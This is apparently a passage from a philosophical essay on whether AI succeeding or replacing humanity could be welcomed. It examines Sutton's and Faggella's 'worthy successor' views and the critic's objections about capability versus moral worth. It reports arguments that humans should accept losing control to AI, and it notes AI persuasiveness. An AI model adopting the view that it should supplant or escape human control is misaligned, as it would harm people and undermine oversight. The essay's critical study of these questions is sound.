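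Something can be dangerous without being superior to us. Mosquitoes are worse than us at almost everything, yet the malaria they carry kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The danger depends on whether a thing's abilities are enough to get past our defences. An argument about losing control to AI does have to claim that AI would prevail in the relevant contest, but not that it would write better novels than we do.

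Human values enter these arguments when someone calls the outcome bad. Most of us think it would be terrible for people to die or lose control of their future, but someone who didn't care could accept every claim about the machines and feel no alarm. That judgement is about what happens to us and doesn't determine what the machines can do.

### From more capable to worthier

A few writers accept that AI may replace humanity and think we should welcome it. One is Richard Sutton, who has worked on learning by trial and error. In a 2023 talk, he argued that we should prepare for AI to succeed us instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and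 power.

Each of these steps can be disputed, but even if all of them are correct, they support only a prediction about who will prevail. The yeast viruses that could no longer make poison displaced the ones that could, but this doesn't show that they deserved to. Sutton needs a further judgement to welcome the outcome he predicts. He regards the change from beings that reproduce to beings that are designed as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of bringing it about.

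Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks such a successor should be conscious and keep developing new powers and forms of value, so not every powerful machine would qualify.

The critic's objection is strongest here. We can find out by counting whether a machine proves more theorems or wins more games than a person, but not whether it matters more. Hardly anyone thinks that a grandmaster matters more than a beginner, or an adult more than a baby, despite huge differences in ability. So when someone infers that a more capable machine is worthier, the critic can fairly ask what standard connects capability to worth.

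Faggella argues that we already use a standard of value that isn't specific to humans. Most people think a human life matters more than an insect's, and they explain this by citing richer experience, deeper relationships or a greater range of things to do and care about. None of these reasons depends on our species. If they are good reasons, a being with much more of all these things could matter more than we do. He also sees no reason why the process that produced human minds and values from much simpler creatures would stop with us. A simple sea creature, if it could have had an opinion, would have been wrong to insist that nothing could ever be more valuable than its own way of life.

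This is a serious reply because it rests on values the critic already holds. Someone who ranks humans above insects because of their minds can't refuse to consider minds greater than ours simply because they aren't human. But the reply is weaker where it assumes that having more of these capacities is always better. We might think that all beings capable of rich experience and of caring about their own futures matter equally, just as we think people do despite their different abilities. A machine could then become our equal in worth, but greater intelligence wouldn't raise it above us. The ability to keep developing new abilities is an even weaker basis for worth, since a being that felt nothing and cared for no one could have it.

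It may also be very hard to tell whether a candidate qualifies. A system's own testimony would be poor evidence of its consciousness, because AI systems are already better than expert debaters at convincing people in conversation, and people are bad at noticing when these systems are wrong.

Even if a machine mattered more than any human, it wouldn't follow that it should replace us. If visitors with richer lives than ours arrived from another planet, we might owe them a great deal without having to give them the Earth. The case for replacement is strongest if, as Moore thought, some things are good simpliciter, so that a universe with more of them is better no matter who loses. If we ask instead, as Kraut does, whom the change would be good for, the people who disappear have an obvious complaint, and a successor we never build has none.

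The critic would go too far in concluding that a being has worth only if humans value it. Slave-owners who placed no value on the lives of the people they enslaved were wrong, even though they had the power to set their society's standards. If a machine could suffer, its suffering might matter even if every human ignored it.
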